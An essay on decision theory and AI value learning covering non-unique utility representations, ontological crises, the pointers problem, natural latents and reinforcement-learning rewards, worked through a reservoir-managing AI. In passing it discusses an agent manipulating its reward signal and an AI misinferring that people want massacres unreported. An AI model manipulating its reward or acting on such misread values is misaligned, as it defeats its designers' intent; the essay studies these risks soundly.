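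Joyce thinks it is absurd to say that the authority has no beliefs beyond those that its preferences reveal. On that view, someone with mild desires couldn't compare the probabilities of very good and very bad events, but could if their desires were stronger. Yet a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think that some events were unlikely. We could instead switch to a theory that delivers a unique probability, but Joyce says that these theories work mostly by "smoke and mirrors". For any two events, they need a pair of prospects where the result of one prospect in the first event is exactly as desirable as the result of the other prospect in the second event. Such prospects often don't exist when one event is wonderful and the other dreadful.

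Joyce would instead treat comparisons of probability as evidence alongside preferences. If an agent's ranking of propositions by probability obeys some standard axioms, exactly one probability function fits it, by a theorem of the mathematician Villegas. The main axiom is that adding the same incompatible possibility to two propositions doesn't change which is more probable. Joyce then adds conditions that connect this ranking with the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent likes Z best and likes X at least as much as Y, but ranks "X or Z" below "Y or Z". Since X is no worse than Y, "X or Z" can be worse only if X is more probable than Y, so the agent must believe that it is. Under these conditions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

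The calculation is short, because c is the only unknown. If P₀ and U₀ are any pair that fits the preferences, and the agent's real probability for some good news X is P(X), then

c = (P(X) − P₀(X)) / (P₀(X) · U₀(X)).

If the authority gives an excellent year a probability of 0.375, then c = (0.375 − 0.25)/(0.25 × 2) = 0.25, and all the other probabilities and desirabilities follow. If it says only that excellent and good years are equally probable, c must be 0.

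In the original reservoir problem, an engineer can single out one representation by knowing that the AI considers the weather independent of the gates. Suppose, as before, that the AI is equally likely to release and to hold, and subtract 4.7 from every value so that T has value 0. With c = 0.1, the probability of rain becomes 0.44 given release and 0.15 given hold. Hold still has a higher value than release (0.83 against −0.99), but the AI now seems to treat opening the gates as a sign of rain. Only c = 0 makes the weather independent of the act, so the engineer can reject all the other representations.

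*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* extends the remedy to beliefs and preferences under suppositions, such as supposing that the AI releases the water. Each supposition starts with its own utility scale. The paper then connects two scales by finding two prospects under one supposition that the agent ranks equally with two under the other. Two matching points are enough to convert between scales, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This gives one set of probabilities and one utility function, with the same zero and unit under every supposition.

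Joyce says in his abstract that the non-uniqueness problem can be ["finessed"]. That seems fair for an AI whose forecasts engineers can read directly. The problem is harder to finesse for people, because their stated probabilities may not be the ones that guide their choices.

### Adding conditionals

Bradley gets uniqueness from preferences alone by adding conditional prospects to the things an agent ranks. One such prospect is "if next year is excellent or good, it is excellent, and if it is poor or terrible, it is poor". To get its value, we multiply the probability of each "if" clause by the desirability of what follows and add the results. Under P and U this is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, the same as the value of the ordinary proposition "excellent or poor". Under P′ and U′ the conditional prospect is worth 0.6875 × 1.33 + 0.3125 × (−1.33) = 0.5, but "excellent or poor" is worth only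 0.44. An authority with the old probabilities is therefore indifferent between the two, while one with the new probabilities prefers the conditional prospect. So we can learn which probabilities an authority has by asking whether it prefers the conditional prospect.

Bradley proves that if preferences over conditional prospects meet his conditions, the probability is unique and the desirability is unique apart from its scale. His earlier paper, *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, reaches the same kind of result.

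But the conditions are demanding. Bradley's mitigation condition requires that for any propositions f and g there is some h such that "f and h" is exactly as good as g. In our example, something would have to make a terrible year as good as an excellent one, and coin tosses can't do that. Bradley admits the condition is strong but regards its role as technical. Joyce objects to a similar assumption in Bradley's earlier work and puts it in the same class as Savage's constant acts.

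Another of Bradley's axioms requires that, for any two prospects, there is a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs, and that every prospect has an opposite. If any prospect has positive desirability, repeated addition then makes desirabilities unbounded above and below. This unboundedness would be enough for uniqueness even without conditionals. Bradley says that a restricted version of the axiom would also work, though the mathematics would be more complicated. Conditionals can still help when desirabilities are bounded, as the example shows, because they let us attach consequences to events in ways that "or" doesn't.

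### Savage's convention

Savage's theorem gives one probability function, but only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the reservoir AI's choices fit other probabilities too. For example, we can double the weight on rain from 0.3 to 0.6, leave the weight on dry weather at 0.7, and divide by their sum to get P(rain) = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46. If we then halve every utility in the rain column, the AI's choices stay the same.

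| | Rain (0.46) | Dry (0.54) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | normal level: 4 | drought: 2 | 2.92 |
| Hold | flood: 0 | normal level: 8 | 4.31 |

These values are the old ones, 3.8 and 5.6, divided by 1.3. The values of all nine of Savage's acts are divided by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

The utility in this table is state-dependent, since a normal level is worth 4 in rain and 8 in dry weather. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, gives the general method. We choose any other probability Q that is positive wherever P is, and multiply the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s). Q(s) then cancels out of the expected utility formula, so every act keeps its value.

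As with the wet and dry months, Savage's postulates can all hold even if one kind of weather makes everything matter half as much to the agent. They guarantee that we can represent the agent with a constant utility for each outcome, but not that the agent actually values outcomes this way.

The difference matters if we replace the agent's probabilities. Suppose the weather service puts the chance of rain at 0.5, and engineers combine this forecast with utilities inferred from the authority's choices. Both the original and the state-dependent utilities fit every choice the authority has made. With the original utilities, release is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and hold is worth 4, so the AI should release the water. With the state-dependent ones, release is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and hold is still worth 4, so the AI should hold it.

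Ordinary learning doesn't cause this problem. Evidence that raises one agent's probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the other's from 0.46 to 0.67. With the halved utilities, release is then worth 3.33 to that second agent and hold 2.67, so both agents release. They continue to make the same choices as long as each updates its own probability and keeps its own utility.

### Does the difference matter?

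Philosophers disagree about whether two representations that produce the same preferences can describe different beliefs. In 2000 Lyle Zynda sharpened the question with numbers that aren't probabilities. He replaced each probability p with 9p + 1, so certainty gets 10 and impossibility gets 1. For the reservoir, rain gets 3.7 and dry weather 7.3. The formula must change too, so for each state we multiply the utility by the new number and subtract the utility once. Release is worth (3.7 × 8 − 8) + (7.3 × 2 − 2) = 34.2 and hold is worth 50.4, each nine times its usual value.

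Zynda suggested that only the features common to all such representations could be real, and argued that the only such feature is the agent's ranking of events by confidence. Alan Hájek replied in 2008 that the thesis that rational beliefs are probabilities is defined by the standard axioms, which Zynda's numbers violate. Elliott thinks this reply assumes that only one set of numbers can describe a belief correctly, which we don't assume about length. When we lay two rods end to end, we normally add their lengths, but we could use a scale on which we multiply them and rewrite the laws of physics to fit. Elliott regards Zynda's numbers as another way to represent the same beliefs.

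Elliott doesn't extend this tolerance to every representation that preserves preferences. Under his test, each new measure of belief must depend only on the old one, and each new utility only on the old utility. The state-dependent table fails because a utility of 8 becomes 4 in rain but stays at 8 in dry weather. He therefore holds that an agent with those beliefs and desires differs psychologically from the original one, even if the two always choose alike. A constructivist, who thinks probabilities are only a way of describing preferences, would say there is no difference.

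Jeffrey-Bolker transformations fail the same test. "Excellent" and "terrible" both began with a probability of 0.25, but the transformation raised one to 0.375 and lowered the other to 0.125. So the two representations don't share even the order of confidence, which Zynda thought might be real. The constructivist could accept this too, and would be right that it makes no difference to an agent that keeps its beliefs and values together. But it matters to engineers who want to keep an agent's values while giving it better forecasts, because they need some evidence about its beliefs to do that.

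### Adding up several people's values

The water authority may want to combine the values of many residents. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show how. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and society's do too. Suppose also that society's preferences are Paretian, meaning that society is indifferent between two options when everyone is, and prefers one option to another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then society's utility is the sum of suitably scaled individual utilities. Later versions of the theorem do not assume that everyone has the same probabilities, and they also show that these conditions can hold only if everyone does.

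Broome found the theorem harder to prove in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, though he had expected the wider choice of utility functions to make it easier. One of his counterexamples shows why. In our version, a city has two residents, a farmer and a boater, who agree that four kinds of year are equally likely.

| Next year is | Farmer's utility | Boater's utility | Residents' probability | City's probability | City's utility |
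|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad for both | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| good only for the boater | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| good for both | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| good only for the farmer | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

The city considers a year good only for the farmer three times as likely as one good only for the boater, although neither resident does. Its preferences still satisfy the Pareto condition, because a proposition worth f to the farmer and b to the boater is worth 2(f + b)/(4 + f − b) to the city, which rises whenever f or b rises. But no permitted change to the three utility functions makes the city's utility the sum of the residents'. The Pareto condition does force the city to agree with the residents on the probability of any proposition that both consider exactly as good as T. For example, everyone gives "good for only one of them" a probability of 0.5.

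Broome's proof relies on two further assumptions. One is that everyone's preferences are unbounded in both directions, which removes the extra freedom in the probabilities. The other is that, for any proposition and any person, another proposition is just as good or bad for that person and neutral for everyone else. Nuclear war is near the bottom of most people's rankings, so for each person there would have to be something equally terrible that left everyone else indifferent. Broome finds this implausible. He also shows that the theorem can fail if either assumption is missing. In his example without the second, no social preferences could be Paretian, satisfy the theory and be represented by a sum of individual utilities.

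Other versions of the theorem do not need unbounded preferences, but they require people and society to rank arbitrary gambles, including causally impossible ones. Broome suspects that these gambles may be what forces society to add up utilities, and thinks this is a reason to be cautious about the theorem. He has more confidence in a version about people's good rather than their preferences. That version uses the same probabilities for everyone from the start, and needs only the weak assumption that each person's good can vary while everyone else's stays neutral. An authority that followed it would have to settle on one forecast before adding anything up, and use that forecast to work out how good each prospect is for each resident, even if the resident expects something else.

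## What happens to an objective when the agent's model of the world changes?

Learning can change the variables in an agent's model as well as its probabilities. Suppose the engineers give the reservoir AI a simple model in which the valley has a single store of water. Rain fills the store, people empty it, and a drought occurs when the store is below a certain mark. The authority scores drought at 2. After some years the AI finds a model that predicts much better. The new model includes soil moisture, three aquifers and the flows between them, but it has no single store, so it has no mark to define a drought. The AI can now forecast what each gate setting will do to the aquifers, but it has no score for any of those forecasts.

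An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and distinctions it uses to describe the world. If its utility function refers to things in one ontology and the agent adopts another, the function may not assign a number to anything the agent now believes in. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent no longer knows what its goal refers to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem as valuing objects that turn out not to be part of better models.

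One solution is to define utility on the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the agent believes causes them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, does this. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests giving the agent a specification of the valued objects and having it search for a match in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

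### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc himself proposes translating the utility function. He works with finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of n hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

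The translation is a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state j is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(j) = Σ φᵢⱼ · U₀(i).

De Blanc looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. We can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The predicted sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀. He measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one approximates the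 other less well.

De Blanc tried this on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column applies his map to a different goal, standing in the right half of the old corridor.

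| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With the original goal, the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle cell gets about half the utility, which seems reasonable, though nobody chose that score.

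The simulation is rough even in a world this small. In the new model, moving left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2. Going through the old model gives cell 2 with probability only 0.355, and cell 1 with probability 0.51.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors, or when the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths.

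Another problem would remain even with more computing power. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Suppose the reservoir flooded a village, and the building at the reservoir's deepest point is either a chapel or a barn. The authority cares which it is, but nothing the AI can do or measure depends on it. Both models then contain two versions of every state, one with a chapel and one with a barn. A map that swaps chapels and barns simulates exactly as well as the correct map, so de Blanc's criterion doesn't determine which to use.

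### Utility on physical worlds

The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks that we should question where we attached the utilities to begin with. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* is his case against defining utility on complete physical worlds. He calls that view reductive utility and breaks it into three premises:

1. A rational agent's beliefs are about which physical world is the actual one.
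2. Its preferences come from a utility function on those worlds.
3. The utility function is computable. A program can take a description of a world and any margin of error, and after finitely many steps return a number within that margin of the world's utility.

The first premise can cause ontological crises, because the function's inputs change whenever the theory of physics changes. The second implies that any moral facts must follow from the physical facts, so no ethical uncertainty remains once the physical facts are settled. The third is attractive because an agent apparently has to compute its utility function to use it.

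Demski instead starts from what the agent can think about. "There is a drought" and "the deep aquifer is below 30 metres" are both propositions that the agent infers from experience, and neither is more basic. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, each can have its own desirability, and the theory doesn't need complete worlds to derive it from. As Demski told a commenter, people can add atoms and quarks to their picture of the world without necessarily changing the rest of it.

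A reader could accept this and still want utilities to be computable. Demski later agreed that he had treated separate claims as one, and called the choice he had offered a "false dichotomy". Both beliefs and values can attach to propositions instead of worlds. Whether utility has to be computable is a separate question, and his argument about it rests on an example.

### The button

An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. To find the utility of 0001000…, a program can read the string until it finds the 1 and then return 10, but if the string is all zeros, the program never stops.

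No program can calculate the utility of every string to within 1. Given the string of zeros, such a program would have to return a number no higher than −9 after reading only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. If it were given a string with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and return the same number, but this world is worth 10. Every computable utility function has to be continuous, meaning that for any margin of error, finitely many digits of a string are enough to determine its utility to within that margin.

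An agent can compute its expected utility without inspecting the whole string. It needs only a probability p that it will ever press the button, which gives an expected utility of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses, 1/4 that it presses on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. The table shows how its expected utility changes if it keeps waiting.

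| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These numbers are coherent. At the start, for example, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day one, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of reaching the second row, worth −3.33. The probability-weighted average is 0. Pressing now is worth 10, so this agent would press immediately.

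A commenter objected that Demski had made the example hard by choosing the wrong worlds. If all that matters is whether the agent ever presses the button, two worlds are enough, and a two-entry table gives their utilities. Demski replied that the agent can only see whether it pressed the button on a particular day, and two worlds are too few to describe these observations. This is a good answer if beliefs and values must use the same set of worlds, as they do in the reductive view. Savage's theory separates outcomes from states, so it could use the two-entry table, but the agent would still need a probability that it ever presses the button.

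### A button pressed by a random program

In a review for the website that published the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts that ontology is a real problem but says that Jeffrey-Bolker offers "only some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their desirabilities change when the agent observes something. It would also have to include a proof that an agent built this way behaves well.

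Demski hopes logical induction can do this. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to statements, including unproved mathematical ones, and revising those probabilities so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them without limit. In Demski's version, the agent has no utility function, only estimates of how good things are, which it keeps revising in the same way. Kosoy thinks Demski has not shown that this works.

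She also doubts that expectations are as easy to compute as the table suggests. In her counterexample, coin tosses select a random computer program, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press by any given day by running all the programs that could have halted by then. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever halts, which is Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can calculate that to whatever accuracy we choose. Running the programs for longer gives better lower bounds, but we can't tell how close they are to the true value. The expected utility, 20p − 10, is therefore uncomputable too.

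Another of Demski's comments suggests a possible answer. The usual theory of probability requires the probability of "ever" to equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. Demski says that a Jeffrey-Bolker agent doesn't have to obey this rule, because no agent could check infinitely many of its beliefs. (Jeffrey's formula does allow the agent to break the rule, though Bolker's continuity axiom, in its full form, does not.) So the agent could pick any probability for "ever" that is at least as high as the sum. If Chaitin's constant is about 0.5 for its programs, it could pick 0.9. But as the days pass without a press, its probability that the button will still go down approaches (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, not 0. It will always expect a utility of about 6, even if the button never moves.

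In the post, Demski acknowledges a similar failure. If there is a benefit to waiting, an agent based on logical induction might put off pressing the button forever, always believing that it will eventually do so. Its beliefs would never contradict each other. He regards this as a problem for AI alignment, since we might object strongly to a system that behaved this way and would need a way to correct it.

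Kosoy questions whether we need uncomputable utilities, since they can leave an agent with no best plan. For example, if pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth −10, pressing it on any day is worse than pressing it the day after. Demski replies that he wants to allow every coherent preference so as not to rule out some that people really have. Where no plan is best, the agent could aim to limit its losses. He admits that he has not yet tested the intuition behind this.

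Kosoy and Demski also disagree about ontology. Kosoy would define utility in the everyday terms people use to state their values, and have the agent treat physics as a more detailed account of how everyday things behave. The reservoir AI would keep "drought" permanently in its model and use the aquifers to predict it. Demski doubts that any one set of everyday terms is enough. People switch between ways of talking, such as the economist's, in which only individuals have utility, and the hippie's, in which places and people have good or bad energy. Reconciling these takes philosophical work that might never be finished. Kosoy answers that people's preferences are only partly coherent, and that an AI should learn how they change rather than expect a theory of rationality to reconcile them. For a water authority with three scores, her approach looks sufficient, as long as every new model of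 the valley can still be used to identify droughts.

### Valuing computations

Kosoy argues that we can deal with ontological crises without giving up utility functions. Her main evidence is a theory she developed with Alexander Appel. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, they consider an agent that is unsure which physical theory is true. Each theory has its own set of physical states, so a utility function defined on the states of one theory would not assign values to the states of another.

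One option is to attach to every theory a map from its states to a fixed list of valued things. The objection is that this makes some absurd theories too simple. If every theory has to refer to paperclips, adding a law such as "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" makes a theory only slightly more complex. An agent that prefers simple theories would then have to take that law seriously.

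Infra-Bayesian physicalist agents attach value to computations. A physical process can carry out a computation, as a calculator does when it adds two numbers, and the same computation can occur in a universe of particles or a universe of fields. An agent that wants diamonds would value certain simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes the agent's joint beliefs about physics and about what programs output, and derives beliefs about which computations the universe runs. The agent must represent its beliefs as sets of probability distributions, which is what "infra-Bayesian" refers to. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

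The theory places an odd restriction on values, the monotonicity principle. Roughly, running more computations can never make the universe worse. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. Most people can easily imagine outcomes worse than nothing. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

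So utility functions can survive a change of physics, but with serious drawbacks. Kosoy says that the theory solves the problem of ontology by taking facts about computations to be the correct ontology, and that other ontologies can then be translated into this one. The authority's engineers would still have to do some of that translation themselves, by deciding which computations amount to a drought.

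### Caring about ghosts

In these examples the agent translates its own values, but an AI that serves people has to translate their values, and it can't read their model of the world directly. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes this difficulty in terms of latent variables, which are quantities a model uses to explain observations but can't observe directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables for us, because we observe only light and sound. Wentworth argues that people's values depend mostly on such variables, and on what those variables really are rather than on our estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

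The latent variables in a person's model may not correspond to anything real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do to help. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these latent variables, and what "correspond" means here. In his view, an AI that uses the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

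The obvious ways of learning what people want don't avoid this problem. An AI could show someone pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank them. The person would rank a world low if its news reports showed mass graves, but would miss a massacre that nobody had reported. The AI might conclude that the person prefers massacres to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank descriptions of its possible actions. But people can't predict all the effects of an action, and some actions don't fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern one. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect.

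One reply to *The Pointers Problem* argues that the AI shouldn't simply replace the person's beliefs with its own. If the AI believes the moon is made of cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, its plans will look bad to them even if it has their utility function exactly right. The reply recommends that the AI learn how people would want to revise their concepts, since they have plenty of practice at giving up concepts like ghosts. This fits the Jeffrey-Bolker result that a utility can go wrong when separated from the probabilities it came with. The reply also implies that there may be no general rule for translating values, because the right translation depends on the person.

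### Concepts that carry over

Some concepts do seem to survive a change of model. Wentworth points out that even an alien could notice the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

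The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to all combinations of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variable explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once we know its value, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.

Given these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

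Let Alice be the water authority and Bob the AI, and let X₁ and X₂ be a month's rainfall records from gauges at the top and bottom of the valley. The authority explains both records by whether the month was wet or dry. If either record alone is enough to tell which it was, the records share that information. The AI's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the records, so it must contain all the information they share. It must therefore determine whether the month was wet or dry, even if it describes pressure systems over the ocean.

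For the other direction, suppose the AI uses the upper gauge's record, X₁, as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation because once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂. The authority's variable must be a function of this latent variable too, so the upper record alone must determine it. The same argument applies to the lower record.

Real gauges are imperfect, so exact natural latents are rare. The theorem therefore has an approximate version, with errors measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty). If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority,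 so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

The guarantee can also be nearly useless. Suppose wet and dry months are equally likely, and each gauge gives a single reading that is right 90% of the time. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the month, so the bound is 0.94 bits, barely less than the 1 bit we started with. If each gauge gives five independent readings, the uncertainty falls to 0.04 bits and the bound to 0.09. The concepts that carry over well are the ones we can infer from many separate observations. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas, which we can measure in any small part of it.

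The assumptions also limit the theorem's use in an ontological crisis. The AI changed its model because the new one predicted better, so the two models agree only about what the old one already predicted correctly. The gauges provide no information about whether the drowned building is a chapel or a barn, so that distinction is not guaranteed to carry over to the new model. Even for a natural latent, the theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't identify which variable in the AI's model to translate. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

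The theory still has gaps. The theorem applies only if each observable determines the latent variable, at least approximately. An earlier version used a weaker condition, that each observable gives as much information about the variable as both do together. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a variable approximately meets the weaker condition, some variable approximately meets the stronger one. According to an update to their post on *Natural Latents*, that proof has a fatal flaw and the problem is still open. The main theorem doesn't depend on this result, but without it we know less about how often the theorem applies. A review of a companion post, also called *Natural Latents*, adds that nobody knows which kinds of environments and agents give rise to many natural latents.

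*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee. It proves that LeJEPA, a method of training neural networks to represent what they observe, recovers the world's true latent variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and change over time in a sufficiently regular way. Among the worlds the paper considers, this holds only for the Gaussian distribution. The theorem concerns the variables that generate the observations. It would help with rainfall, but people's concepts may not correspond to those variables, and the concept of a ghost doesn't.

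Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks arrive at similar representations, and that some of these match human concepts. The match may be weak for abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared people with 21 language models by how often their responses to words fell into each of several categories. On abstract words, even the best models had a correlation with people of only about 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer systems have since overtaken. But different associations don't necessarily mean different concepts. A farmer may associate drought with dust while a banker associates it with unpaid loans, and they can still agree about which years were droughts.

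### Is a low aquifer a drought?

Suppose the reservoir AI follows Demski's advice. It adds propositions about aquifers to its algebra and keeps the old ones, so "there is a drought" is still worth 2 and "the level is normal" is still worth 8. It then forecasts that holding the water will leave the reservoir full but the deep aquifer low. The old model did not include this condition, and the authority never said whether it counts as a drought or as normal.

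If the AI gives "drought" a probability of 0.4 in this condition and "normal" a probability of 0.6, and still values them at 2 and 8, the forecast is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6. If it gives "drought" a probability of 0.9, the same forecast is worth 2.6. Both values are consistent with Jeffrey's formula. More measurements might not help, because the AI could know exactly where all the water is and still not know what the authority means by a drought.

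The propositional approach helps here because a Jeffrey-Bolker agent can value droughts directly and be uncertain about how to define them. On the reductive view, the engineers would have to define a drought in physical terms before the AI could value anything. But the 0.4 is the translation, and the theory doesn't supply it. The AI would have to get it elsewhere, perhaps by asking the authority.

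## What does a reward signal in reinforcement learning value?

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward after each step it takes. Most of the theory describes the system's surroundings as a Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define one by listing its parts. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each starting state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to every transition from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. Finally, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a history is

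G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Suppose the reservoir is either full or low each week, and γ is 0.5.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | release | low | 6 | 8 |
| full | hold | full | 2 | 6 |
| low | hold | full | 0 | 4 |
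| low | release | low | 1 | 3 |

The last column is the return from taking the action and then acting optimally. Releasing from a full reservoir gives a reward of 6 now and leaves the reservoir low. A low reservoir is worth 4 from next week on, so the return is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. The AI should release when the reservoir is full and hold when it is low.

Discounting by powers of γ is restrictive, but it keeps the agent's plans stable. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent with a different discount function deciding whether to join a gym. At the start, it values joining and exercising at 1 and going home at 0, so it joins. After paying, it values exercising at −1 and going home at 0, so it goes home. Only discounts proportional to γᵗ rule out such reversals in every environment.

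### States, transitions or histories?

Engineers write the reward for transitions, but the AI ranks whole histories by their return. When the reservoir is low, it gives up a reward of 1 to refill, because the resulting history has a higher return. It therefore seems better to treat histories, rather than transitions, as the outcomes and the reward function as a compact way of writing a utility for them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make a similar distinction using terms from linguistics. Rewards are the syntax of a goal, and the preferences they induce between policies are its meaning, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

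We can fit this into Savage's theory, but his states are not the states of a Markov decision process, because the AI's actions can change those, for example by filling the reservoir. A Savage state would have to specify in advance how the environment would respond to anything the AI might do. A policy is then an act, because it gives a history for every such state, and the return is the utility of that history. State neutrality holds because a history has the same return whichever state produced it. The rectangular field assumption is a problem, because it requires acts that give a history with a rainy week in a state where that week is dry, which is contradictory.

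In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "the reservoir is low in week 3" is a proposition. Leaving aside rewards the AI has already received, its desirability corresponds to the value of a state in reinforcement learning, which is the expected return from that state onwards. Like the desirability of rain, this depends on what the AI expects to do. A low reservoir is worth 4 if the AI will act optimally, but 2 if it will release every week. The value of a state is the average value of the actions available there, weighted by how likely the AI is to take each one, which is Jeffrey's formula.

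Many current algorithms depart from that formula. They make the agent choose at random, with better actions more likely, and add a bonus for how evenly it spreads its choices. Suppose two actions are worth 8 and 6. Softmax, a standard version of this rule, picks the first with probability 0.88. The average value is 7.76 and the bonus is 0.37, so the total is 8.13, which is more than either action is worth. This violates both the Averaging axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

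*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) reconciles the bonus with expected utility by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and using other axioms for the agent's own choices. One is that the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. Another is that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the action became unavailable. Together with conditions requiring that improvements never count against an action or a choice, these axioms allow only softmax and its bonus when there are at least three actions. The second axiom is strong, as Pitis acknowledges, and much of the result depends on it. An agent that accepts this axiom values being able to choose, in addition to the histories its choices lead to.

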